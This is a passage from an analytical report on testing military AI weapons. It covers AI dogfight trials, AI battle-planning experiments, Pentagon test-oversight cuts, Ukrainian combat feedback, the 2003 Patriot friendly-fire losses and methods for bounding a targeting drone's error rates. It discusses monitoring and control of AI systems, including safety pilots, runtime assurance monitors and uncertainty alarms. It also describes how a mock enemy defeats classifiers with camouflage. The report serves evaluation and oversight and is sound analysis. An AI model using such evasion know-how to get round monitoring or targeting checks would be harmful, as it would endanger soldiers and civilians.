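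AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. Their opponents and weapons were simulated, so a bad manoeuvre could not cause a collision with another aircraft. The flights were mainly meant to reveal differences from the simulated results, and DARPA's programme manager reported some differences but no major problems.

In 2023 the agents faced a real F-16 with a human pilot. They began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finally flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DARPA announced in 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights.

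This is good evidence that the staged approach worked, though the safety pilots had little time to correct a late mistake. If 1,200 miles per hour was the speed at which the aircraft approached each other, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in about a second:

1,200 miles per hour = 1,760 feet per second

2,000 ÷ 1,760 ≈ 1.1 seconds

Safety pilots would therefore have to step in on suspicion, before a mistake was obvious. They never did, which suggests that the agents stayed out of positions that alarmed experienced test pilots, though it doesn't show that every decision was sound.

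Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Correcting problems found in one flight before a later one was an engineering achievement, but it left assessors with results from a series of different versions. Even if a single version had completed 21 independent flights without a failure, this would show with 95% confidence only that it failed on fewer than about 13% of flights.

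DARPA did not publish who won the dogfights, so outsiders can't judge how well the agents fought. The tests also show very little about target recognition, since there was only one opponent and everyone knew which aircraft it was. The Air Force has now moved on to a larger effort. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reported that piloted flights and autonomy tests had recently begun on other F-16s that AI agents can fly. With several aircraft, testers could more easily test one version of an agent over many flights.

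### Attack plans in eight seconds

The Air Force's DASH experiments belong mainly to the third layer, because they compare people working alone with people using AI tools. Major General Robert Claude said that in DASH 2, the weapon-matching round in the summer of 2025, staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the tools produced about 400 times as many plans per minute.

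Some of the plans would not have worked. Claude gave the example of a tool that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer might easily overlook such an error, because the plan looks sensible unless the reader knows both the sensor and the forecast. Claude attributed the errors to developers having only two weeks to build their tools, and expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

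Checking uses up much of the time saved. Suppose an officer needs one minute to check each AI plan and the staff's own plans need no further check:

staff: 3 plans ÷ 16 minutes ≈ 0.19 plans a minute

AI and officer: 10 plans ÷ 10.13 minutes ≈ 0.99 plans a minute

The speed advantage falls from 400 times to about five, before the officer has thrown out any bad plans. Being five times faster would still be very useful in a war.

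These errors don't contradict the Air Force's finding that the software was about as accurate as people, since people also write plans that fail. But the number of errors matters as well as the rate. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. If 30% were invalid, as with the tool that needed an adjustment to one algorithm, 1,800 of every 6,000 solutions would be bad. Checking all 6,000 at a minute each would take 100 hours, so an officer would read a few and rely on the software to rank the rest.

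The result was much better in DASH 3, where 97% of the best tools' plans were viable, against 48% of people's plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports details that make the gap harder to interpret. The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems under time pressure. Most had trained for air operations but also had to plan across land, sea, space and cyberspace, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone worked with unclassified substitutes for real performance data.

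People and tools received the same 20 or so pages of background documents, but the company behind the 97% result had also reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software. The planning time of under a minute appears to leave out that work. In a war, someone would have to repeat at least part of it whenever the commander's guidance or the weapons data changed.

In DASH 2 a tool made a mistake about weather, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully represent weather. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that developers have fixed that kind of mistake. A useful next test would give the same tools new problems in which cloud, wind and icing change the right answer.

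Colonel Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Proposing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, and errors in different steps were independent, only about two-thirds of plans would come through without an error:

0.97^13 ≈ 0.67

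*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a later experiment.

### Testers who arrive too late

The 2023 National Academies study urged the Air Force to test AI systems continuously throughout their lives, instead of in a sequence of separate tests, and to name a senior leader to promote the change. GAO's December 2025 audit suggests that programs across the Pentagon still run separate tests in sequence. The audit covered weapons in general, but its findings matter particularly for learned models because developers retrain them often.

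GAO compared test policies with four practices of successful commercial companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using up-to-date digital models of the product, and asking users for feedback throughout. The policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted these practices. The policies for the software and urgent-needs routes included more of them. How early testers get involved with a drone may therefore depend on which route its programme office chooses.

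The auditors also looked at eight weapons programmes. Officials from nearly half said they had not consulted testers when they drew up their acquisition strategy, the plan that shapes what the contractor must deliver. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. If the drone's testers are brought in after the contract is signed, they may have no right to see the training pictures.

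GAO made 13 recommendations, most of them variations on the same few changes for different parts of the Pentagon:

| Who should act | Recommendations | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon-wide test and engineering offices | 3 | Partly agreed |
| Pentagon acquisition office | 1 | Agreed |
| Air Force | 3 | Agreed |
| Army | 3 | Agreed |
| Navy | 3 | Partly agreed with 2, rejected 1 |

The Navy rejected a requirement for written agreements on how users would give feedback during testing, saying its policy already called for working with fleet operators. The Pentagon's test officials accepted that early involvement was sound practice but said they had no authority to require it until the acquisition office changed its policy. The Air Force agreed to everything but pointed to existing rules that GAO had already judged inadequate. The count of seven agreements out of 13 therefore probably overstates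 how much will change.

The Pentagon also objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not intended to, and its report supports the testers on this point, describing tests as the "canary in the coal mine" for programmes that began with unrealistic promises.

### The shrinking test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads an independent office that Congress created in 1983. The armed services run their own operational tests, and the office approves the plans for major programmes and judges whether the tests were adequate. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year by removing redundant work that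 the law did not require.

The number of posts later recovered to 45. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives figures for the areas that remained after the reorganisation:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

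The cyber assessment staff is nearly back to its former size, but the land warfare staff, which might be responsible for the drone, has only about a quarter of its former posts. The office also closed a directorate that dealt with emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The office now oversees fewer programmes, but has more of them per civilian post. Its list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025 because some had ended or merged and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. That works out at about 2.1 programmes per civilian post before the cuts and 3.8 at the January 2026 staffing level. These ratios are only a rough guide because they leave out military staff.

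Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes outside their expertise, with a particular gap in electronic warfare. As a result, the office might not notice if a drone test left out jamming. Staff also feared that the services would use fast-track routes to avoid operational tests. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the main fast-track route, which is outside its formal mandate. As Defense News notes, GAO identified a risk but no case of an undetected fault reaching troops. Such a case would also be harder to find with fewer people looking.

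### Ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, from October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out its "Responsible AI" policy, which aims to make AI systems safe and trustworthy while speeding up their adoption. The policy is based on six tenets in a 2021 memo. By February 2026, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI.

GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, including systems that recognise targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

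A team that has looked for risks ought to find some, so the first answer isn't necessarily bad news. The other two are more worrying. A project without a monitoring plan may not have paid for recording equipment or set aside staff time to study the results. Still, ten projects can't represent 378, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

The CDAO's Responsible AI division, which should help these projects, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and GAO reported that it was unlikely to fill the rest. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes a further finding that the council for coordinating this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon said they had run into problems in that period that they could have solved better together.

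GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's duties and meeting schedule and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had not made the changes by 22 October, only eight days after the report appeared.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth summed up the Pentagon's reasoning in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The Pentagon would rather risk wasting money on a weapon that fails than risk soldiers having to fight without one while they wait for a perfect version. In January 2026 he applied the same argument to AI, saying that moving too slowly was a greater danger to national security than imperfect alignment.

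Delay is a real problem. GAO found in June 2025 that major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years in 2019. A classifier delivered after 12 years will have learned from pictures of vehicles that an enemy may no longer use. A slightly worse classifier now could save more soldiers than a better one later, if commanders know its weaknesses and use it accordingly.

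That condition is hard to meet without testing. An army can accept more acquisition risk by building five prototypes quickly and expecting four to fail, but it needs testers to find out which four. Fielding a faulty one endangers soldiers and any civilians nearby, rather than just wasting money. The strongest case for speed therefore requires more testers, working earlier. Hegseth's November memo includes plans to modernise test facilities, but also to reduce oversight and test requirements. The cuts to the test office came first, and GAO's evidence so far shows that they have reduced the depth of the office's oversight, but not that they have brought good weapons to troops sooner.

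### Britain and Ukraine

Other countries publish less about how they test learned weapons. In April 2023 Britain hosted a trial with Australia and the United States at Upavon in Wiltshire. Drones and ground vehicles used shared AI models to detect and track military targets, including tanks. Britain's Ministry of Defence announced that the teams had retrained models while the drones were in flight and exchanged models between countries, but it gave no error rates in the announcement.

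Retraining in flight could help a classifier handle an unfamiliar kind of camouflage. It also produces a version that no one has tested. Engineers could reject any new version that scores worse on a fixed set of labelled pictures, but this would repeat only the first layer of testing. The new version's effect on the rest of the drone and on its operators would remain untested until someone used it.

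Ukraine often tests the layers together. When soldiers of the Achilles Brigade tried a new navigation system for ground robots on a combat mission, they tested the model, the robot and their own ability to work with it. Since July 2025, the state-backed technology group Brave1 has also invited foreign companies to send weapons for Ukrainian troops to try at the front. The companies train the users online and receive reports on how the weapons performed.

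Testing at the front is more realistic than testing on any range, and developers hear about faults quickly, but error rates are much harder to measure there. On a range, testers know where every tank and truck is, so they can count the tanks that a drone missed. Soldiers at the front may see what a drone hit, but they seldom know how many tanks it flew past.

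## What can be learned only after fielding?

A test before fielding covers one version of the drone's classifier, used by a crew new to it against soldiers playing the enemy. A few months later, the season has changed, real opponents have studied the drone, its operators have grown used to it, and engineers have probably retrained the classifier. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides for Pentagon testers, therefore warns that testing "cannot stop at deployment".

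### How test results go out of date

Engineers can foresee some distribution shift, such as the first snow, and test for it. An opponent's response is harder to foresee, because the opponent starts work on it only after meeting the weapon. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026) reports that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur guided artillery shells from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Excalibur doesn't rely on a learned model, and its earlier test results may have been sound until Russian forces learned to jam the shells.

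Operators' behavior can also change after fielding. Someone who has seen 200 correct alarms in a row may barely look at the next one, and so catch fewer of the classifier's mistakes than they did in the test.

### An update that improves the average

Retraining can make a classifier better overall and worse on one kind of vehicle. Suppose engineers add the 500 pictures of crane trucks and run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 civilian trucks:

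| Type of truck | Number tested | False engagements, old version | False engagements, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane trucks | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Concrete mixers | 200 | 2 | 30 |
| All others | 9,700 | 158 | 97 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 132 |

The overall error rate falls from 2% to 1.3%, but the rate for concrete mixers rises from 1% to 15%. One possible cause is that the model learned from the new pictures to rely less on anything that looks like a gun barrel and more on a large round shape in the middle of the vehicle. That would reduce mistakes about cranes but increase them for mixers, whose drums look rather like turrets. In a town under reconstruction, where one truck in five is a mixer and one in a hundred has a crane, the retrained version would have an error rate of 3.8%, twice the earlier version's 1.9%.

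Testers can catch this if they compare the versions type by type and have enough pictures of each. With only 10 mixers in the test, the new version would have about a 20% chance of getting them all right. If nobody had listed mixers separately, the table would show only an improvement.

Test data also becomes less reliable each time engineers use the same pictures to choose between versions of a model, because they favour versions that happen to suit those pictures. The CDAO slides advise testers to save some data for later, since they will almost certainly divide it badly the first time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a similar risk after fielding. If engineers keep tuning a weapon to one theatre of war, it may get worse in other places that its training data covered but where nobody has tried it.

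### What monitoring needs

To investigate a false engagement, engineers need the image, the classifier's score and model version, the drone's altitude and angle, and the operator's decision. A drone that destroys itself also destroys any onboard recorder, so it has to transmit this data before impact, and jamming may prevent that. Patriot units in the 1991 Gulf War could have kept such records but generally ran without recording data, apparently for fear that the recorders would cause malfunctions. An army could partly fill the gap by flying reusable, unarmed drones with the same classifier over the same roads. People could then check the footage for tanks the classifier missed and trucks it mistook for tanks.

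Alarms for unfamiliar inputs can work before anyone knows what a drone hit. On the patrol road, the original classifier marks about 39 of every 1,000 vehicles. If that number suddenly rises to 120, either many tanks have arrived or something new is causing errors, and someone should look at the pictures. A drop is easier to misread. If the enemy puts every tank under a new kind of net, the classifier marks fewer vehicles, and the army may conclude that the tanks have left.

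Commanders also need a rule for when to withdraw a version, and they should write it before fielding, while nobody has a stake in the answer. At the river crossing, where nearly all the vehicles are armoured, about 0.2% of the vehicles that the classifier marks are trucks. The army might withdraw a version if 3 attacks in a batch of 200 checked ones hit trucks. At the expected rate of 0.2%, this would happen by chance in about 1% of batches, while at a rate of 5% it would be almost certain. Even then, the rule would take effect only after drones had hit three trucks. American programme offices get little help with such rules. Lugo and Davis found that the main software acquisition guidance contains little or nothing on handling performance that drifts over time.

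### Why the truth about hits is scarce

All of this depends on ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of what the drone hit. Nobody can safely inspect a burning vehicle behind enemy lines, and the video often stops before impact. Units also have more reason to report a destroyed tank than a destroyed truck.

Suppose 1,000 drones attack and 600 hit the right target. If units report 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, headquarters receives 540 successes and 120 failures:

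540 ÷ (540 + 120) ≈ 82%

The true rate is 60%. If engineers retrain the classifier on those reports, they also get few examples of the mistakes they most need to correct.

Ukraine's published total of successful drone strikes has a more basic gap, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, counted 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, all confirmed by drone video. Video is better evidence than a soldier's memory, but the success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. The same total would be a 41% success rate from 2 million attempts and 16% from 5 million.

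A strike can hit its assigned coordinates and still be a terrible mistake. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile struck a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times reports that former military officials blamed outdated information that people had fed into Maven. The missile probably hit the coordinates it was given, so a log that compared only aim and impact would record a success. Much of what the public knows about the error comes from journalists and from Amnesty International's study of satellite images. Air Force Times also reports that the Pentagon had cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%, and the team that assesses civilian casualties for US forces in the Middle East from ten people to one. With so few people checking, a low number of known mistakes is weak evidence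 that the real number is low.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Patriot followed programmed rules rather than a learned model, but its crews, like the drone's operators, had to decide whether to trust a machine's classification.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces how several faults combined:

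- The Patriot's software looked for flight paths typical of anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Its criteria covered missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq had, and the descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's device for identifying itself as friendly had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew didn't know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.
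- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. The American psychologist Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

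As a quick fix, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before firing. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how this contributed to the next loss. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The fix had changed what the "ready" order did, and apparently nobody had tested it with the people who would give and receive that order.

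Hawley, who studied the losses for the Army, found that several operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not warn them about it. Everyone assumed that operators would compensate, but no test had checked whether they could. The Army said in a post-war briefing that after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

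The war also showed how often such mistakes happened. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles. The two losses amount to about one in 20,500 flights. To show in advance, with 95% confidence, that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 61,400 flights without a loss, more than the coalition flew in the war. Yet Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. As with the drone on a road with few tanks, a rare error caused a large share of the attacks because real targets were also rare.

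The Army could have learned some of this without a war. Hawley had described the dangers of relying on automation in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. A realistic test with tired crews, missing equipment and hundreds of friendly aircraft could have exposed the misplaced trust, but it would have been much less likely to include the exact combination of faults that killed the Tornado's crew.

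Investigators could read the Patriot's rules and judge them too broad, but the board found that they often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire errors. With a learned classifier, they would also have had to infer the rules from its behaviour. When the Army later tested new software meant to fix the problems, Hawley reports, errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". The human errors in the test were mostly ignored in the request to release that software.

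After the second loss, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, no more missiles came. An army that may have to withdraw its drone's classifier needs a replacement, such as an earlier version or a human pilot.

### Combat feedback in Ukraine

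Ukraine revises its drones much faster. Its forces collect video in DELTA, a battlefield data system, people label the frames, and companies train models on them. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a set of 5 million labelled frames, drawn mostly from DELTA, and a separate data service that more than 100 companies use for intercepting aerial targets. The ministry says that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use against enemy targets and that a person still makes the final decision to attack. According to CSIS, developers favour small models, trained on small datasets, that run on cheap chips and can be quickly retrained when the enemy changes its camouflage.

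Soldiers and manufacturers told CSIS that learned guidance raises hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The figures are consistent, since a 15% hit rate means about seven drones per hit and a 75% rate means about 1.3. But they come from the same people, so one doesn't confirm the other. CSIS adds that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point of the target.

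The ministry says its software detects 70% of enemy equipment shown in drone video, taking 2.2 seconds per item. Calculating that percentage requires a count of all the equipment in the video, and if human analysts made the count, it leaves out anything hidden too well for them to find. The ministry gives no figure for false alarms.

Wartime use can produce far more trials than any test range. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. That makes at least 5,000 AI-guided attacks, compared with the 2,995 failure-free trials needed to support an error rate below 1 in 1,000. The attacks would count as trials only if someone had checked every result and the model had stayed the same. If the developer had updated the model monthly, the attacks would be split among three versions,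 and each version might have too few.

Results may also become outdated before anyone has collected enough of them. Army Technology reports that countermeasures can make even the best drone variants obsolete within a few weeks. Combat feedback is therefore most useful for finding faults, because one clear video can be enough to reveal one.

### Deaths as test data

"This is the place where you can understand whether your system works," says Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, in Hunder's *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*. The moral objection is that some of this understanding comes from killing people by mistake. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, who agrees to take part and can leave, a truck driver killed because the classifier confuses concrete mixers with tanks had no choice about taking part. Engineers can learn from the death,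 but the driver gains nothing from the next version.

Defenders of early fielding reply that delay also leads to deaths. Small Wars Journal's *Ukraine Bets on AI* (2026) quotes Tsvok as saying that AI already helps Ukraine hold territory against a larger enemy and reduces the risk to its soldiers. If a drone with known weaknesses would save ten soldiers a week, holding it back for a six-month trial programme would lead to about 260 deaths, which would not appear in accident reports.

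This is a strong reply for a country under invasion, but the lives saved are mostly those of the army's own soldiers, while a false engagement also endangers civilians who had no say. Nor does it justify skipping tests that take little time. At 100 trials a day, 299 approaches to civilian trucks take three days. An army can also begin where mistakes do least harm. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that an interceptor that automated 95% of the engagement shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone less than a year after the first prototype. A Shahed has no crew, so the developers could learn from the attempt without killing anyone aboard.

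Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry that policymakers who are unsure what their weapons can do may seek conflicts in which to test them. It is hard to tell how much this motive would matter beside the other reasons for going to war. A milder version, in which companies seek to test their systems in a war already under way, is easier to see. Hunder reports that foreign AI companies want Ukrainian combat data and the chance to try out their systems, and The Insider describes Ukraine as in effect Palantir's largest testing ground for military AI. Fedorov called such arrangements "win-win" because partners train their models on data from a real war while Ukraine gets new technology sooner. Ukraine did not choose the war and has good reason to accept the help. But a supplier can learn as much from a failed attack as from a successful one, while the soldiers and civilians nearby suffer the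 consequences of the failure.

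## What would it take to determine capabilities in advance?

Testers could learn much about a learned weapon before anyone fields it. They would need a stated operating envelope, access to the model and its data, secret test images of real enemy equipment, a determined mock opponent, a validated simulator, independence, a fixed version of the weapon and a pass mark chosen in advance. Most of these requirements are organisational rather than scientific, but each conflicts with something an armed force or its suppliers want. The results would hold only inside the operating envelope, so the weapon also needs safeguards for when it operates outside it.

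Officials first have to know which weapons contain a learned model. Porter and colleagues report that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI. None said yes, although the centre itself had counted several hundred that did. Budget worries or politics may have contributed, but people also disagree about what "AI" means. Porter and colleagues therefore suggest looking for anything that makes decisions based on information about its surroundings.

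### A claim that a test could refute

An army's claim about the drone might read: "Between May and September, in daylight, from 100 to 300 metres up and within the mapped area around the river crossing, the drone marks fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian trucks for attack and misses fewer than 1 in 10 armoured vehicles." Testers can tell from this claim which conditions to sample and which results would prove it wrong, and a commander can tell when the figures stop applying.

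Few requirements are this clear. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems says they are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. Its guidebook on AI-enabled systems adds that the department needs a test programme it can carry out, not just a requirement that is testable in principle. At 100 approaches a day, testers could support the claim about trucks in a month, if the drone made no mistakes. A claim of fewer than 1 mistake in a million approaches would be just as clear, but supporting it at the same rate would take about 82 years.

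The military obstacle is that armies buy weapons before they know where they will fight. If a drone's envelope ends in September, its commander cannot rely on it in October, so officials are tempted to write "all weather" without test results to support it. They could instead extend the envelope as results come in, adding October once testers have flown the drone that month. Secrecy is also difficult because every drone crew needs to know the envelope, but an enemy who obtains it learns when and where the drone is weakest.

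### Data, weights and logs

Testers who have the weights can run the exact model on as many pictures as they like without flying. They can also check whether the developer trained on the test pictures if they have the training data. Suppose 400 of 1,000 test trucks also appear in the training data. If the classifier gets all of those right and mistakes 12 of the other 600 for armoured vehicles, the testers will report an error rate of 1.2% when the rate on new trucks is 2%. Testers can use logs to find out why a trial failed, for example whether the classifier gave a truck a high score or the steering software drifted onto it.

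Porter and colleagues want testers to have rights to the decision software, the way it learns and the data it generates. They report that suppliers' commercial secrecy has already kept testers from seeing inside several systems that would otherwise be transparent. They also recommend building a recorder into each system, with a secure way to collect the data, so that exercises and real missions add to the evidence.

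Suppliers have reason to resist, since the model may be their most valuable property. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began within five months, exposed a conflicted strategy. A buyer probably has the most leverage before signing a contract, while several suppliers are still competing. If a supplier refuses to hand over its weights, the two sides could agree to let testers examine them on the supplier's premises without taking a copy.

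### Test pictures that the developer has never seen

Testers need a secret set of test pictures, because developers can tune a classifier to pictures they know. The pictures should show real enemy vehicles, since a classifier that recognises a plywood copy of a tank may have learned to recognise plywood rather than tanks.

Real enemy vehicles are hard to get. An army that has captured three tanks of a new type can photograph each one a thousand times, but it still has evidence about only three. The captured tanks may also be burnt out, or lack the nets and extra armour that working crews add. Intelligence agencies may have better pictures, but sharing them would reveal what the agencies' satellites or agents can see, so testers might be unable to show the developer which pictures the classifier got wrong. This secrecy keeps the developer from fitting the classifier to the test pictures, but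 it also makes errors harder to fix. Testers could divide the pictures into a set that the developer may study after a failure and a set that stays secret, although this leaves fewer vehicles in each.

### A mock enemy with time to think

To find out what a determined enemy could do, a separate team needs a copy of the classifier, several weeks, and permission to use any paint, net or decoy that an enemy could obtain. The team might report that five people with a copy of the classifier found no way to hide a tank in six weeks. This result is not an error rate, but it gives a commander some idea of how much effort an enemy would need.

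Porter and colleagues also want testers to compare how quickly an enemy can find a weakness with how quickly engineers can correct it. Suppose the mock enemy needs three weeks to find a net that hides tanks, and the engineers need five weeks to collect pictures, retrain the classifier and test it again. The drone would then work as tested for about three weeks in every eight. If the engineers needed only one week, that would rise to three weeks in every four.

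Programme managers have little to gain from this kind of test, because a good mock enemy makes their weapon look bad. The test report also explains how to defeat the drone, so few people can be allowed to read it. Porter and colleagues add that armed forces may need to change their culture, since they are used to testing against a fixed list of threats.

### Simulation, and fielding in steps

Testers have to check a simulator against real flights, but they have the least data for the most important situations in war, which involve enemy vehicles and tactics they have never observed closely.

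Porter and colleagues propose a staged introduction for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They compare it to the training of hospital doctors, who learn all the skills but start by practising only the least risky ones under supervision. The drone might first carry only a camera and mark vehicles for analysts to check. Next, it could attack with an operator's approval, while its recorder logged what it would have done alone. If the record was good, the army could let it attack by itself at the river crossing, and later elsewhere.

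This could produce a lot of evidence. Twenty reconnaissance drones that each passed 50 trucks a day would add 1,000 observations a day, ten times as many as the test range provides. But many would be of the same trucks on the same roads, and someone would have to establish what each vehicle really was. An army under attack may also be unwilling to use armed drones as cameras for months.

### Who tests, which version, and what counts as a pass

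Developers want to sell the drone and commanders may want it quickly, so neither should decide whether it has passed. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, removing the human operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Independent assessment therefore matters more for the drone than for a rifle. Finding independent experts is difficult because many of the people who understand these models work for the companies that sell them, and the Pentagon has been cutting its own independent test office. Assessors from an allied country could help if the army trusted them with the classifier.

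Test results apply only to the version tested. If engineers retrain the classifier every month, and testers need a month to support the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, the next version will arrive just as they finish. The army can update less often, pay for more test ranges, or accept a weaker claim, but all three options are unattractive when the enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks.

The assessors also need to fix the pass mark before they see any results. A test that a bad classifier has only a 5% chance of passing seems strict, but a developer who may keep submitting new versions will eventually get lucky. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 14 bad versions passes is:

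1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%

The rule should therefore state how many trials testers will run, how many failures they will allow, and how many versions the developer may submit. Officials who have spent heavily, or whose soldiers are dying for lack of a weapon, will want to relax it. The rule can allow for that by naming the official who may field a drone that failed, and requiring that person to record the measured error rate and the reason for fielding it. The army would still get its drone in an emergency, and its commanders would know how often it had failed in testing.

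### Keeping the drone inside its envelope

Ordinary code can enforce limits that the drone can measure, but it cannot detect whether a truck is of an unfamiliar type. To handle such cases, engineers can try to build a model that estimates how well it is likely to do a task in the conditions it faces. DARPA started a programme on this, Competency-Aware Machine Learning, in 2019.

One simple method is to train five classifiers on the same pictures from different random starting weights. If their scores for a vehicle are 0.97, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.96, they agree and the drone can proceed. If the scores are 0.97, 0.40, 0.88, 0.15 and 0.70, the picture is probably unlike those in the training data, and the drone should hold fire. But all five classifiers learned from the same pictures, so they can agree and still be wrong. If mud was a good sign of a tank in those pictures, all five may mistake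 a muddy truck for a tank.

Testers can measure how well such an alarm works by leaving some types of truck out of the training data and checking whether the alarm reacts to them. Suppose it catches 90% of unfamiliar vehicles and wrongly reacts to 5% of familiar ones. On a road with 10 unfamiliar vehicles among 1,000, it would catch 9 of the 10 and wrongly react to about 50 familiar vehicles. Those false alarms do little harm if nearly all the vehicles are trucks, because the drone should not attack trucks anyway. At the river crossing, however, they would let about 45 of 900 armoured vehicles through.

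For steering, engineers can use runtime assurance, in which a simple trusted controller takes over near a safety limit. On the drone, a monitor would check the position several times a second and hand over to a controller that only turns the drone around. The monitor has to act early enough:

switching distance = speed × (time between checks + time to turn) + position error

For a drone that flies at 20 metres per second, checks its position every 0.1 seconds, needs 3 seconds to turn and knows its position to within 15 metres:

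20 × (0.1 + 3) + 15 = 77 metres

If an enemy jams satellite navigation and the position error grows to 500 metres, the distance rises to 562 metres. The drone also has to detect that its position has become less certain, because otherwise the trusted controller will work correctly but use the wrong position.

The controller also needs a safe action to take. A reconnaissance drone can fly home, but a one-way attack drone may not have enough battery to return and would then have to come down somewhere with its explosives. An interceptor that holds fire may let a missile reach a barracks. Designers of factory robots can usually make stopping the safe choice, but for each weapon someone has to decide whether doing nothing is safer than risking a mistake.

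An envelope leaves out some reasons not to attack. Wood and Rebera point out that a system may correctly identify enemy soldiers as lawful targets while missing something that would make a person question the attack. They argue that nobody can write down all these reasons, so armies should train commanders' judgment and rely on it. They also describe judgment as a resource that can run out, which is a reason not to use it on approving hundreds of routine alarms.

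### DARPA's search for guarantees

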